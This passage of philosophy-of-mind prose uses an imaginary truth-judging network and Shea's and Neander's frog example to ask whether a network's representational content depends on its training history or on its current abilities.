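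Experiments can also show how the imaginary model responds to its first negated statements. Suppose it answers "correct" to "Paris is not in France". Either its vector represents the match and is right, or it represents truth and is wrong about an unfamiliar kind of statement. Which of these is true depends on what determines content. For Shea, content depends on the circumstances that shaped the behaviour, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as a fly. The philosopher Karen Neander ties content to what an animal can tell apart, so on her view the frog correctly represents something small and dark. Shea objects that her view doesn't explain well why the frog would do badly in a place full of pellets. Shea and Neander can agree about everything the frog does and still disagree about what its cell represents.

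Suppose two teams train the imaginary model from the same starting weights, on the same statements in the same order. One team labels each statement by judging whether it is true. The other looks up the city in an atlas and checks whether it lies in the country named. Because no statement contains "not", the labels are identical, and so are the finished networks. If what a network represents depends on its training history, the two networks could still represent different properties, because the teams checked different properties to produce the labels. They must represent the same thing if only a network's current abilities matter. Every probe and every edit will give the same result on both networks, so no measurement of them could decide between these two theories.
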